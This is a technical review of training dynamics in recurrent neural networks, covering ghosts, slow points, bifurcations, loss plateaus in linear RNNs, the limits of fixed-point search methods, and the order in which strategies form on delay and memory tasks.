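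Doubling the delay divides the critical learning rate by 32, or by 16 if the loss is averaged over the trial. The lower rate makes the plateau much longer. At the critical rate, a run from r = 2.47 × 10⁻³ takes about 170 updates to reach the optimum for T = 100 and about 5,400 for T = 200. Dinc and colleagues expect standard remedies to help little. Momentum can carry r past the optimum, and optimisers that adapt their step size take larger steps on the flat plateau, just before small steps become necessary.

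### A network of 100 neurons

To test the model, Dinc and colleagues trained a rank-one network on the same task. Its recurrent matrix is the product of two vectors, W = m nᵀ, and its 100 neurons have tanh activation functions and biases b. The variable κ = nᵀx, where x is the vector of firing rates, then obeys its own equation:

τ dκ/dt = −κ + nᵀtanh(mκ + b).

One can plot the right-hand side after every update and count its zero crossings. There is always at least one, because tanh is bounded and so κ cannot grow without limit. The required delay was 100 ms, ten times the neurons' time constant τ.

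With a low learning rate, the loss dropped abruptly and the norm of the gradient rose sharply as a ghost formed, a new place where the curve came close to zero without touching it. After every epoch, the network had exactly one fixed point between −15 and 15. With a higher learning rate, the curve touched and crossed zero in a saddle-node bifurcation. The network was then stuck with almost no gradient, even in a version that could also train the steepness of its output function.

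The low-rate network improved on the model by settling after a period of oscillation and reducing its loss further. This happened because training sharpened the curve around the ghost. The escape time depends only on the product γβ, so a network that can adjust both γ and β can make the final escape more sudden without changing the delay. The output then spends less time between 0 and 1. Dinc and colleagues link the model to the network by assuming that the loss depends on the weights only through r, but the later sharpening shows that this assumption is an approximation.

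Both of the model's outcomes occurred in the network, but its architecture and task allow few other strategies. Dinc and colleagues also found ghosts in networks that learned to discriminate or match cues, and bifurcations also contributed to learning in those networks.

### Memory for a continuous value

Delayed addition, a task that requires memory instead of timing, provides a broader test. One input channel delivers a stream of random numbers, a second marks two of them with pulses, and the network must output their sum at the end of the trial. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, trained piecewise-linear networks of 40 units on this task and saw two phases. Accuracy hardly improved in the search phase, then rose quickly in the comprehension phase, which began with a sudden jump. One network reached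 the jump at epoch 120, while another with the same design needed about 2,500 epochs.

The arrangement of slow points changed within a few epochs at the jump, and later training refined it. Haputhanthri and colleagues call such a change "geometric restructuring", which includes both bifurcations and changes in slow regions that contain no fixed point. In some runs, restructuring produced only a small spike in the loss.

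They also asked why the search phase lasts so long. At each epoch they measured the angle between the latest weight change and the direction to the final weights. The two directions agreed better than chance in both phases, but much better after the jump. This suggests that the gradient on the plateau is poorly directed as well as small, so fixing vanishing gradients alone would not remove the plateau. However, the measure treats each run's final weights as the goal, so a network that first has to go around an obstacle in weight space would score badly even if every early step were useful.

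### Flatness and fixed points in 97 networks

Haputhanthri and colleagues trained 100 rank-one networks on delayed addition, using the latent variable κ as the output, so that they could reliably tell slow points from fixed points. They excluded three networks whose accuracy never exceeded 0.3, leaving 97 for analysis.

The successful networks stored the running sum in κ, which required an approximate line attractor, a stretch between 0 and 2 along which κ hardly moves when no number has to be added. The stretch need not contain a fixed point. A trial lasts 200 ms, so if κ drifts at 0.0001 per millisecond, a stored 1 becomes 1.02 by the end. In the example that Haputhanthri and colleagues show in detail, the stretch formed between epochs 1,000 and 1,200 without a bifurcation, and the loss dropped as it formed.

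To measure this in all the networks, they calculated a flatness score, the total length of the intervals in which both the speed of κ and its slope are small. The score jumped together with accuracy at the end of the search phase. It kept rising as accuracy improved, and the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.87 across networks. The median number of fixed points was not clearly related to accuracy. The correlation with flatness is unsurprising, because κ is the output and the task is to hold a number, which comes close to requiring a flat stretch. The finding about fixed points is more informative, because a network could have solved the task with a row of closely spaced attractors instead.

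About a fifth of the 97 networks, or about 19, had only one fixed point during and after the growth of the flat stretch. These networks gained the ability without a bifurcation. Haputhanthri and colleagues also report that the median network had one fixed point at the end of training, which means that at least 49 networks did. Another 30 or more networks must therefore have had additional fixed points for a time and lost them by the end. These networks did undergo bifurcations, but they could do the task without the fixed points that those bifurcations had created.

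The mean number of fixed points nevertheless jumped at the end of the search phase, so bifurcations were correlated with the transition. A flat stretch makes such bifurcations likely. Suppose κ drifts upwards at 0.0001 per millisecond everywhere between 0 and 2. If a small change in the weights reverses the drift in the middle of the range, a stable and an unstable fixed point appear. The speed is still at most 0.0001 per millisecond, so the error after 200 ms remains at most 0.02. A network with a nearly flat curve is always close to a bifurcation and can cross it in either direction with almost no effect on the task. The growth of the flat stretch can therefore cause both the drop in the loss and the extra fixed points.

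The evidence applies to trials of fixed length. If the network had to hold the number for ten seconds, the same drift would add 1 to it, and a true attractor might become worthwhile. It is also unclear how far the result extends to tasks that ask for a choice between a few separate states, which do not need a continuous range of states.

### Plateaus in linear networks

A linear network cannot have two separate attractors. Without input, if the zero state is stable, it attracts every other state. Such a network cannot implement the automaton for parity, but it can learn to integrate or remember an input, and its loss can still plateau and then drop suddenly. The plateau and drop must then have a cause other than a new attractor.

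Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025), in *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, studied networks that read T inputs and produce one output at the end. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the weights already line up with the directions that matter for the task. The network then splits into independent modes, each with three numbers. The input strength a determines how strongly an input enters the mode, the recurrent factor b multiplies the state at every step, and the output strength c determines how strongly the mode affects the output. An input at step t influences the output with strength c·b^(T−t)·a, whereas the task requires some strength s_t. The loss for one mode is

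½ Σ_t (s_t − c·b^(T−t)·a)².

The plateau comes from the multiplication. The gradient for a contains the factor c, and the gradient for c contains the factor a, so when both are small, neither can grow quickly. Suppose that b = 0, a = c and the last input should have strength s. The product p = ac then changes over training time as

dp/dt = 2p(s − p).

If s = 1 and p starts at 0.0001, the loss is still at 92% of its initial value at time 3, then falls to 25% at time 4.6 and below 1% by time 6. p grows exponentially from the start, but the loss barely changes until p is no longer negligible. p = 0 is an unstable fixed point of training, not of the network's own dynamics. Linear feedforward networks have the same kind of plateau.

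The recurrent factor starts growing later because its gradient contains the product ac. At b = 0 it grows at the rate ac·s_(T−1), which is close to zero until the input and output strengths have grown. As b increases, earlier inputs begin to reach the output and add to the gradients of a and c, so the three numbers reinforce each other. Inputs near the end of the sequence contribute more to this process. At b = 0.5, an input three steps before the last counts an eighth as much as the last one. Proca and colleagues conclude that a network learns a mode faster when the mode's required strengths are larger and occur later in the sequence.

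A task with several modes can therefore produce several drops in the loss. If b = 0 and two modes start at p = 0.0001, the one with s = 2 reaches half its final strength at time 2.5 and the one with s = 0.5 at time 8.5. The loss falls in two steps, although the zero state remains the only attractor.

When the task is to add up all the inputs, the ideal recurrent factor b is exactly 1. At this boundary, the zero state no longer attracts nearby states, and every state along the mode is a fixed point. But the loss drops before b reaches 1. With four inputs, b = 0.9 and the best choice of ac, the loss is 1.4% of its initial value. Proca and colleagues found that networks approached the predicted solution in simulations with small random weights and no assumption about their alignment.

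They also describe "phase transitions" between tasks. The trained value of b switches from near 0 to a large value as the early inputs become more important relative to the last one. Like the boundary that van Rossem and Saxe found, this switch does not happen within a single training run.

### An eigenvalue that leaves the crowd

The networks of Proca and colleagues start out aligned with the task. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues, 2025) includes the alignment in its theory. The network receives random noise and must output a leaky integral of it, in which each input fades at a rate q*. At first the recurrent weights are small and random, with eigenvalues clustered around zero, so each input fades at a rate close to 1, the natural decay rate of the units.

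Learning begins with an alignment phase. The read-in weights, which bring the input into the network, and the readout weights amplify each other along the average of their initial directions. Together they add a component to the recurrent matrix along this direction, and one eigenvalue escapes from the cluster. In the theory's units of training time, this takes about

½(1 + q*) · ln(1 + 4(1 + q*)/σ),

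where σ is the scale of the initial weights. For q* = 0.2, the result is 1.9 at σ = 0.2 and 3.3 at σ = 0.02. Each further tenfold reduction in the initial weights lengthens the plateau by about 1.4.

After the escape, two numbers describe the whole network. One is the common strength u of the read-in and readout weights, and the other is the decay rate q = 1 − λ, where λ is the escaped eigenvalue. The network's response to a brief input is u²e^(−qt), and the loss is

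L = u⁴/(2q) − 2u²/(q + q*) + 1/(2q*).

For q* = 0.2, the loss starts near 2.5. With the best choice of u, it is 1.11 at q = 1, 0.46 at q = 0.5, 0.10 at q = 0.3 and zero at q = 0.2. The eigenvalue rises from near 0 to 0.8, which is below the value of 1 at which the zero state would lose its stability. Bordelon and colleagues call the final network a "detuned line attractor", in which the state decays slowly along a line instead of staying in place.

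The terms with q in the denominator make the drop sharper than in a feedforward network. To show why, Bordelon and colleagues fix u at 1 and let q* approach zero. The decay rate then obeys dq/ds = −3/(2q²), where s is training time, so q³ falls at a constant rate. Starting from q = 1, the decay rate is still 0.79 after half the time needed to reach zero, 0.46 after 90% of that time and 0.22 after 99%. The ghost model behaves the same way, with r^(5/2) in place of q³. In both, the closer a parameter is to a bifurcation, the more a small change in it lengthens the network's timescale, so the gradient grows. A bifurcation can therefore affect learning even if training never crosses it.

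This kind of plateau depends on small initial weights. If these weights are large enough that the initial cluster includes the required decay rate, the network can combine timescales it already has, and its recurrent weights hardly change. In the limit that Bordelon and colleagues analyse, the error then follows linear dynamics during training, so the loss is a sum of decaying exponentials. Such a sum falls fastest at the start, so it cannot have a plateau followed by a drop.

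Eigenvalues follow more complicated paths when the target is more complicated. When the network must learn a damped oscillation from very small weights, one eigenvalue and then a second escape along the negative real axis. They collide and leave the axis as a complex pair, and the network begins to oscillate as its activity decays. This is a qualitative change in its response, but the zero state remains stable, so no attractor has appeared or vanished. Bordelon and colleagues could not derive these collisions and instead started their reduced model after the escape. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, found that the network's interaction with its environment also matters, since otherwise identical linear networks follow markedly different learning trajectories in closed-loop and open-loop training.

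Noise inside the network can lengthen the plateau or make it permanent. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, added random fluctuations to the units in a similar model. During alignment, the read-in and readout weights along a direction with noise level n grow at the rate

−(k + n/4) + √(n²/16 + 1/(1 + q*)²),

where k is the strength of a penalty on large weights and the units' natural decay rate is 1. For q* = 0.2 and no penalty, this rate is 0.83 without noise, 0.62 at n = 1 and 0.30 at n = 4. The weights therefore align with the least noisy directions, and if every direction is noisy, the plateau lasts longer. With a penalty of 0.5, the rate at n = 1 is still positive, at 0.12, but at n = 4 it is −0.20. Small weights then shrink back to zero and the drop never comes.

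## How to tell a fixed point from a slow point during training

Whether training crossed a bifurcation can depend on the sign of one small number. In the ghost model, that number is r, and the model has a stable fixed point only if r is negative. A short trial looks nearly the same whether r is slightly negative or slightly positive. Researchers can't read r from the weights of a network with a hundred units, so they search for states where the network barely moves and then have to decide whether each is a fixed point or a slow point.

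### Minimising the speed

Sussillo and Barak (2012) introduced the usual search method in *Opening the Black Box*. An optimiser starts from many states, normally ones the network visits during its task, and lowers half the squared speed, q = ½‖F(x)‖², the quantity that defines slow points. Because q is zero only at fixed points, stable or unstable, the search can converge on a saddle, whereas the network's own dynamics carry the state away from one. This matters for detecting bifurcations because a saddle-node bifurcation creates an unstable point along with each stable one.

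Sussillo and Barak's main example was a network of 1,000 units with three outputs, each of which had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input. From 600 starting states, the search returned 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors (one for each combination of signs), 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and two had four unstable directions. They then gradually raised the strength of one pulse from 0 to 1. The state passed closer and closer to a saddle before it switched to another memory, which showed that the saddle mediates the switch.

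A search of this kind can miss fixed points, and this one seems to have done so. In a continuous-time network with bounded units, each fixed point counts as +1 if it has an even number of unstable directions and −1 if it has an odd number. By the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, the total must be 1 unless a fixed point sits exactly at a bifurcation. The one-unit network with two stable states and one unstable state gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, but the 26 points give 8 − 16 + 2 = −6. If all 26 are true fixed points, the search missed at least seven others; otherwise, it counted some slow points as fixed. This check is inferred from the published counts and does not appear in the paper. Missing points matter little when explaining how a trained network switches memories, but they would matter when comparing successive epochs, as they do with SCYFI.

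### What a tolerance can resolve

*FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) implements the method as a software toolbox, and others have since written their own versions. A numerical search almost never returns a q of exactly zero, so the user must choose a value below which a point counts as fixed.

A ghost tuned for a delay of T = 100 has a minimum speed of π²/(4T²), or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, so q is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. It would be classified as a fixed point with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ but not with one of 10⁻⁹.

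The result also depends on the time step. The toolbox canns computes q from the difference between one state and the next, with a default threshold of 10⁻⁸. If each update covers one unit of time, the ghost's q is above this threshold and the ghost is classified as a slow point. With steps of 0.1, each update moves the state a tenth as far and q falls to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The ghost is then classified as a fixed point, even at a tolerance of 10⁻⁹.

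For a time step Δt, the ghost model gives q = π⁴Δt²/(32T⁴). Solving for T gives the longest delay at which a tolerance still separates the ghost from a fixed point:

| Tolerance on q | Longest delay, Δt = 1 | Longest delay, Δt = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 42 | 13 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 132 | 42 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 235 | 74 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1,320 | 418 |

Another toolbox, rnntoolkit, runs in single precision and has a default tolerance of 10⁻¹². Single precision leaves little room to lower the tolerance, because rounding an activity just under 1 introduces an error of up to 3 × 10⁻⁸, and in a network of 1,000 units such errors alone can produce a q of about 4 × 10⁻¹³.

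The delays in the table are for a ghost with a curvature β of 1. The delay depends on the product of β and the minimum speed. A ghost with ten times the curvature therefore produces the same delay at a tenth of the speed and a hundredth of the q, so no single tolerance can suit all networks.

Sussillo and Barak did not need to distinguish fixed points from slow points, because they wanted a linear approximation of the dynamics and showed that this can also work near a slow point, provided that the remaining speed is negligible on the timescale of the task. (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) describe other difficulties with linearisation, including choosing which fixed point to expand around.) Some researchers still use "fixed point" for both. In *JEDI*, a method for inferring network weights from neural recordings, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) searched for slow-moving points,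 which they describe as "commonly referred to as fixed points". The difference hardly matters for their purpose, but a claim that training crossed a bifurcation depends on it.

The Jacobian gives a more sensitive test than q. At a ghost, one eigenvalue is exactly zero. At the stable fixed point for r = −2.5 × 10⁻⁴, equally far on the other side of the bifurcation, the corresponding eigenvalue is −2√|r|, or about −0.03, which is much easier to distinguish from zero than a q of 3 × 10⁻⁸. In networks without a rank constraint, Dinc and colleagues classed a speed minimum as a ghost if one eigenvalue was effectively zero and all the others were negative. This test also needs a threshold, because −0.03 is also close to zero compared with eigenvalues near −1.

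### Searches that stop too early

When a search ends with q well above the tolerance, it may have found a slow point, or it may have stopped too early. Haputhanthri and colleagues searched their piecewise-linear networks from 500 states, taking 1,000 gradient descent steps from each with a step size of 0.1. The squared speed fell but did not reach zero, which they took as a sign of slow points that are not necessarily fixed.

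We can also infer from their published algorithm that it could give the same result next to a true fixed point. Suppose the state is displaced from the fixed point in a direction along which one update moves it by only 5% of the displacement. Each descent step then multiplies the displacement by 1 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.9995, so 61% of it remains after 1,000 steps. Networks that hold information over a delay are likely to have such directions.

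In a piecewise-linear network, one can apply SCYFI's sign check to the region where the search stops. The check determines whether that region contains a fixed point, so no tolerance is needed. A solution just outside its region can also indicate a ghost. In the earlier example of a single unit with slopes of 0.5 and 2 and h = −0.01, the two virtual fixed points lie at −0.02 and 0.01. Neither is an actual fixed point, but the state slows to 0.01 per step as it passes between them.

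Haputhanthri and colleagues preferred minimising the speed because it works for any architecture, but they acknowledged that it cannot fully distinguish slow points from fixed points without analytical help.

### Reading the latent equation

In a rank-one network, zero crossings in the speed of κ distinguish fixed points from slow points only if researchers sample the curve finely enough. Haputhanthri and colleagues evaluated it at 100 points between −3 and 3, about 0.06 apart, and counted the sign changes. A pair of fixed points closer together than this can fit between two grid points and go unnoticed, so some of the networks they classed as free of bifurcations may have had one. The effect on the task would have been negligible, as in the earlier example of a nearly flat curve. With a curvature of 1, κ would drift by less than 0.02 between two such fixed points during a trial, and answers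 within 0.04 of the true sum counted as correct.

Few networks are low-rank by design. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) offers a possible way to build small nonlinear models of the others. It uses activity data to identify low-dimensional surfaces that attract nearby trajectories and are tangent to the eigenspaces of a fixed point. The dynamics on such a surface serve as the model. The method needs a fixed point to start from, so it would reveal a ghost only if the ghost lay on a surface belonging to a fixed point elsewhere.

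### Longer runs and longer delays

The simplest approach is to let the network run far past the end of the trial and see where it settles, as Ribeiro and colleagues did for their bifurcation diagrams. This finds stable cycles and chaotic states, which a search for zeros of q cannot find, but it misses saddles, and any sufficiently slow passage looks like a resting state. In the ghost model, a run of length D that starts at the slow point and does not escape rules out only values of r above π²/(4D²). A run ten times as long lowers this limit a hundredfold, but no finite run lowers it to zero.

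The same limit applies to behavioural tests. If a network trained on delays of 100 still works at 10,000, it could be relying on a ghost only if r were below 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, ten thousand times smaller than the training task requires. No finite test can exclude such a small r, but gradient descent is unlikely to produce one, because the training loss hardly improves once the passage through the ghost takes longer than the trial. A network that relies on a ghost should therefore fail at delays not much longer than those it was trained on, while a network with a separate attractor for each answer should keep working. This prediction is an inference from the ghost model.

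Two studies of formal languages included tests of this kind. Pollack used an unbroken run of 1s, and van Rossem and Saxe used strings up to a thousand times longer than those in training. A slow passage is unlikely to explain success at that length. Dinc and colleagues and Haputhanthri and colleagues report performance only at the delays used in training, so their papers don't test the prediction for memory tasks.

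Longer delays would distinguish between the views better on some tasks than on others. In delayed addition, accuracy would fall in a network with one stable fixed point, but also in a network with five, because κ drifts to the nearest one and the network eventually loses the sum. Counting the different outputs that remain after a very long delay would be more informative, since the first network would have one and the second would have five.

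### Which input, and how much noise

A network's fixed points depend on its input. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. They kept each frequency's input on while searching and found one fixed point per frequency, and each existed only with its own input. The renn toolbox also computes the speed at an input the user chooses.

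Dinc and colleagues set the inputs to zero, reasoning that inputs in their tasks are sparse. This suits tasks in which the network receives no input during the delay. Haputhanthri and colleagues also searched without input, but in delayed addition a random number arrives at every step, so they found their slow points under a condition that hardly ever occurs in a trial. A network that has learned the task must ignore the unmarked numbers, so the landscape may change little with the input by the end of training, though it could change a great deal earlier.

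The choice of input can also change when a bifurcation occurs during training. In the one-unit network with w = 2, a constant input of 0.2 lowers the bias at which the negative attractor disappears from 0.533 to 0.333. If the task supplied this input and training raised the bias only to 0.4, an analysis at zero input would find no bifurcation, although the network would have lost the attractor during the task.

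Noise blurs the distinction further. Suppose that random kicks to the ghost model spread κ by σ√t over a time t. By a standard formula for motion in one dimension, the mean time that κ needs to pass from far below the slow region to far above it is

(√(2π)/σ) ∫₀^∞ z^(−1/2) exp[−(2rz + z³/6)/σ²] dz.

The table compares a ghost with a stable fixed point equally far from the bifurcation.

| Noise σ | Ghost, r = 2.47 × 10⁻⁴ | Fixed point, r = −2.47 × 10⁻⁴ |
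|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | never passes |
| 0.001 | 199 | about 6 million |
| 0.003 | 185 | about 770 |
| 0.01 | 119 | 156 |

With little noise, a memory lasts for 200 time units on one side of the bifurcation and is practically permanent on the other. At σ = 0.01, the two durations differ by about 30%. A network's failure at long delays is then weak evidence against an attractor, because noise can push the state out of a shallow basin. Dinc and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every neuron at every step in some networks, but searched for speed minima in the noise-free equations. How much of this noise affects the slow direction depends on how it averages out across neurons. Noise matters even more in the networks that imitate hidden Markov models, because their orbits exist only with noise.

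### Comparing checkpoints

Training changes the weights in finite steps, and researchers usually analyse the network at only some of those steps. Dinc and colleagues counted the fixed points of their rank-one network after every epoch, but their plots for unconstrained networks show only selected epochs, such as 1,001 and 3,001. Those plots would not show a pair of fixed points that appeared and vanished between two selected epochs.

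A point that seems to disappear between checkpoints may still exist, because a numerical search can miss it. In a network that learned to compare two cues, Dinc and colleagues saw a slow point at one stage of training and correctly report only that it "was not found" later. Suppose 1% of starting states lead to a particular point. A search from 500 independent starts has a 0.7% chance of missing it, and over 100 checkpoints the chance of missing it at least once is about 48%. If only 0.1% of starting states lead there, each search has a 61% chance of missing it.

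Even a search that finds every point doesn't show which point at one checkpoint corresponds to which at the next. Matching each point to its nearest neighbour is least reliable near a saddle-node bifurcation, where fixed points move fastest in response to the weights. It would be safer to change the weights gradually along a straight line from one checkpoint's values to the next and follow each fixed point. This would show whether a bifurcation lies on that line, although training may have taken a different path.

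Haputhanthri and colleagues correlated the weight matrices from different epochs of one run and found long periods of near-constant weights, separated by abrupt changes that coincided with the restructuring of slow points. Such correlations can guide where to save checkpoints more densely. Their plots of the slow points need careful reading, because they chose the three axes from the activity of the fully trained network and projected all earlier checkpoints onto them. The plots would miss any early structure that lay in other directions, so an arm of slow points that looks new may partly be existing structure that rotated into these axes.

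Other methods compare the dynamics of whole networks without searching for fixed points. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) note that researchers often compare low-dimensional activity patterns, for example by canonical correlation analysis, which looks for matching directions in two sets of data. Dynamical similarity analysis compares how activity evolves over time. It fits a linear model to each network's trajectories, using time-delayed copies of the data to capture some nonlinear behaviour, then measures how closely a rotation can align the two models.

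Such a measure would probably not detect the bifurcation itself if it were applied to successive checkpoints. If κ starts at zero, it reaches 0.0065 after 25 time units in the ghost in the table and −0.0059 in the system with a fixed point. The analysis could barely tell the two systems apart from trajectories that end there. Trajectories that include the escape differ greatly from those of the system with a fixed point, but the trajectories of two ghosts with escape times of 32 and 100 also differ greatly, even though no bifurcation separates them. Dynamical similarity analysis is therefore better suited to finding the epochs in which the dynamics changed. A search for fixed points can then examine every update in those epochs.

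## The order in which strategies form

Researchers can follow how a solution forms during training by finding the network's fixed points, slow points and cycles at successive epochs. Dinc and colleagues did this for a rank-two network that learned delayed cue discrimination. The network receives a cue of +1 or −1 for 10 ms, must keep its output at 0 for a delay of 50 ms, and then must output the sign of the cue for another 50 ms. No signal marks the end of the delay. Each of the 100 neurons has a time constant of 10 ms, so a neuron without recurrent input would retain less than 0.01% of the cue's effect by the end of the trial.

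A rank-two network has two latent variables, so its attractor landscape fits in a plane. One latent variable could in principle be enough for this task, but the rank-one networks that Dinc and colleagues trained did not reach accurate solutions.

### Attractors for the answers and ghosts for the delay

The loss dropped sharply twice within the first 8,000 epochs. During the first drop, a bifurcation gave the network two attractors, one for each answer. The state moved to the attractor that matched the cue, so the network answered correctly but too early. During the second drop, two ghosts formed near the boundary between the answers, one for each cue. The state then lingered at a ghost during the delay and moved to the matching attractor in the response period. After that, the loss fell gradually while training tuned the passage times, and extended slow regions eventually formed.

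The attractors in this network therefore represent the answers, while the memory of the cue depends on which slow channel the state is passing through. An attractor could not hold the cue during the delay because the state has to leave by itself, as in the delayed-activation task. One of the two loss drops coincided with a bifurcation and the other with the formation of ghosts, so neither mechanism alone explains the whole sequence.

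The targets suggest why discrimination came before waiting. Suppose that the loss is the squared error averaged over the 110 ms trial. A network whose output stays at 0 is wrong only in the response period, so its loss is 50/110, or 0.455. Waiting alone does not improve on this. If the network gives the same output a for both cues in the response period, its mean squared error there is 1 + a², which is lowest when a = 0. But if the output has the correct sign and a constant size a from the start of the trial, the loss is

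[60a² + 50(1 − a)²] / 110,

which falls to 0.248 at a = 0.455. Telling the cues apart thus removes almost half of the loss before the network can wait, and only then does waiting become useful. A full-strength answer from the start would give a loss of 0.545, which is worse than no answer at all, so the early answers should be weak or slow to build up.

### Waiting before comparing

In the match-to-sample task, a second cue follows the delay, and the network must output 1 if the two cues match and 0 if they differ. Dinc and colleagues used 30 ms cues, an 80 ms delay and a 50 ms response period. Their rank-two network acquired its abilities in the opposite order. Early in training, several ghosts appeared and disappeared while the loss changed abruptly, but these ghosts did not preserve or compare the cues. The network responded the same way on every trial, much like a network trained only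 to delay its output.

Later, several cycles formed, with ghosts on and near them. In the finished strategy, the ghosts provide the delay by keeping the state near them until the second cue arrives. The cycles organise the comparison. The second cue either moves the state onto a larger cycle, which produces a positive output, or leaves it on a smaller one, where the output stays at 0.

The same calculation explains the reversed order. If half of the trials are matches, a silent network has a loss of 25/190, or 0.132. A network that waits and then outputs 0.5 on every trial halves this to 0.066. Remembering the first cue does not lower the loss by itself, because when both cues are equally likely to be +1 or −1, neither one alone gives any information about whether they match. To lower the loss further, the network must remember the first cue and combine it with the second.

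| What the network can do | Loss, cue discrimination | Loss, match-to-sample |
|---|---|---|
| Output 0 throughout | 0.455 | 0.132 |
| Wait, then respond identically on every trial | 0.455 | 0.066 |
| Give the correct answer without waiting | 0.248 | Impossible before the second cue |
| Wait, then give the correct answer | 0 | 0 |

This explanation is inferred from the targets and assumes that gradient descent first finds whichever ability lowers the loss by itself. One could test it by changing the targets of the discrimination task from +1 and −1 to 1 and 0. The loss of a silent network would then be 0.227. Waiting alone would reduce it to 0.114, and discrimination alone to 0.124. Because these reductions are similar, the order should vary more between networks.

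### The same orders in full-rank networks

Dinc and colleagues also followed one full-rank network on each task. On cue discrimination, the loss fell sharply within about 200 epochs as two new fixed points appeared, and the network could then map each cue to its answer. A ghost formed later, but it delayed the answer to only one of the cues. For the other cue, the trajectory took a longer, curved path through state space, which delayed the answer. A longer path can therefore create a delay without a slow point, and a search for speed minima would not find this part of the strategy.

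By epoch 1,001, the full-rank match-to-sample network, trained with a delay of 150 ms, had a ghost that delayed every response, whatever the cues. A slow point with at least one unstable direction appeared next, but a later search did not find it. Additional fixed points then formed and, together with the ghost, came to control how the state moved during the delay. As in the rank-two network, the ability to wait developed before the ability to compare the cues.

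On each task, the strategies thus formed in the same order in both architectures, although the rank-two network compared cues with the help of cycles and the full-rank network used fixed points. This finding is based on four networks, which Dinc and colleagues present as representative. They provide training videos for several random seeds but do not report how many networks followed each sequence. They also do not claim to predict which of the many possible solutions a full-rank network will learn.

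### A change at epoch 800

A stage of learning can also leave almost no trace in the loss. One of the delayed-addition networks that Haputhanthri and colleagues trained had a search phase of about 2,500 epochs. Near epoch 800, the loss rose briefly and then returned to its previous level, with no lasting effect on accuracy. The spike could easily be mistaken for a failed update.

Haputhanthri and colleagues calculated the singular values of the recurrent weight matrix and of the weight change at each epoch. Around the spike, the weight changes became unstable and the weight matrix began to move away from its earlier values. It did not return to them, so the network had not simply recovered from the spike. A second arm of slow points also appeared in state space around the time of the spike. Near epoch 2,500, the arms developed into a plane-like structure, and accuracy jumped.

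A plane can hold two numbers, so the network could in principle store both addends separately. The rank-one networks trained on the same task had only a line and stored a running sum. If the network did store the addends separately, the second arm would be a plausible intermediate step, because one additional slow direction is of little use until the network can write a number into it and read it out.

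The change at epoch 800 could be called a preparation because the new arm persisted and later became part of the solution, but this does not show that the network needed it. Restarting training several times from the weights at epoch 700, with different random batches, could test this by showing whether any run reaches the plane without this intermediate stage. Haputhanthri and colleagues examined 19 networks and confirmed that the weights and their updates behaved differently around the main jump than they did 400 epochs later. That comparison concerns the visible jumps, so it does not measure how common hidden changes are.

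### Slow points or limit cycles

A network can also replace a strategy that already works. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-two network to keep its output at 0 for 150 ms and then at 1 for 50 ms. After the first loss drop, a line of slow points delayed the output for the required time, and the state came to rest at a stable fixed point after the trial. Over later epochs, the line bent into a curve. By the time the oscillations in the loss had died out, the network had a limit cycle, a stable closed orbit that the state kept following after the trial.

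Both versions produce the correct output during the trial, with neurons becoming active one after another. They differ only after the trial, when one settles and the other repeats the sequence. The appearance of the limit cycle is a bifurcation, but it happened after the network had learned to delay its output.

Kurtkaya and colleagues explain the choice between the two mechanisms by how large a learning rate each can tolerate. They compare the ghost model with a state that moves around a circle at a trainable frequency r. Its horizontal position is

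x(t) = sin(2πrt),

and the output is 1 whenever x is negative. The output therefore switches on after half a turn, at time 1/(2r). For equal delay and response periods of length T, the optimum is r = 1/(2T). Below r = 1/(4T), the state does not complete half a turn within the trial, so the output remains 0 and there is no gradient. Just above the optimum, the gradient of the normalised loss is 6T, and the distance to the flat region is 1/(4T). A single update can cover this distance if the learning rate reaches

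α* = (1/(4T)) ÷ 6T = 1/(24T²).

With the same normalisation, the limit for the ghost model is 3π⁴/(32T⁴). The table lists both limits, with T in units of the neurons' time constant.

| Delay T | Critical learning rate, ghost | Critical learning rate, limit cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 15 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

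The ghost tolerates larger updates than the cycle when delays are short, but smaller ones when delays are long. If the delay is much longer than the response period, the exponents change from −4 to −5 for the ghost and from −2 to −3 for the cycle, so the cycle still tolerates larger updates.

This result depends on which quantity training adjusts. If training adjusted √r in the ghost model instead of r, the critical learning rate would be π²/(8T²), about 30 times the cycle's at every delay. Using r is reasonable, because small weight changes near a saddle-node bifurcation alter r roughly in proportion. But the delay at which the two columns cross depends on arbitrary units, so it should not be used as a prediction for real networks. The model also does not fully explain why the rank-two network changed its strategy, because in the model a learning rate that is too high sends a ghost into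 a region without a gradient, not towards a limit cycle.

### The map from 35,000 networks

To test the prediction, Kurtkaya and colleagues trained more than 35,000 full-rank networks. Most learned cue discrimination with two output channels, a 30 ms cue and a 50 ms response period, while the delay and learning rate varied. At short delays, many successful networks came to rest after the trial, and the researchers counted these as slow-point solutions. Limit cycles became more common as the delay increased. Training failed when the delay was too long for the learning rate.

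This map changed in a version of the task where the network also had to return its output to 0 after responding. The slow-point solutions disappeared, leaving limit cycles as the successful strategy. A network that comes to rest in an answering state would fail this version, whereas one on a cycle leaves that state anyway. The added requirement affects how the network stores the memory, even though it applies only after the memory has been used.

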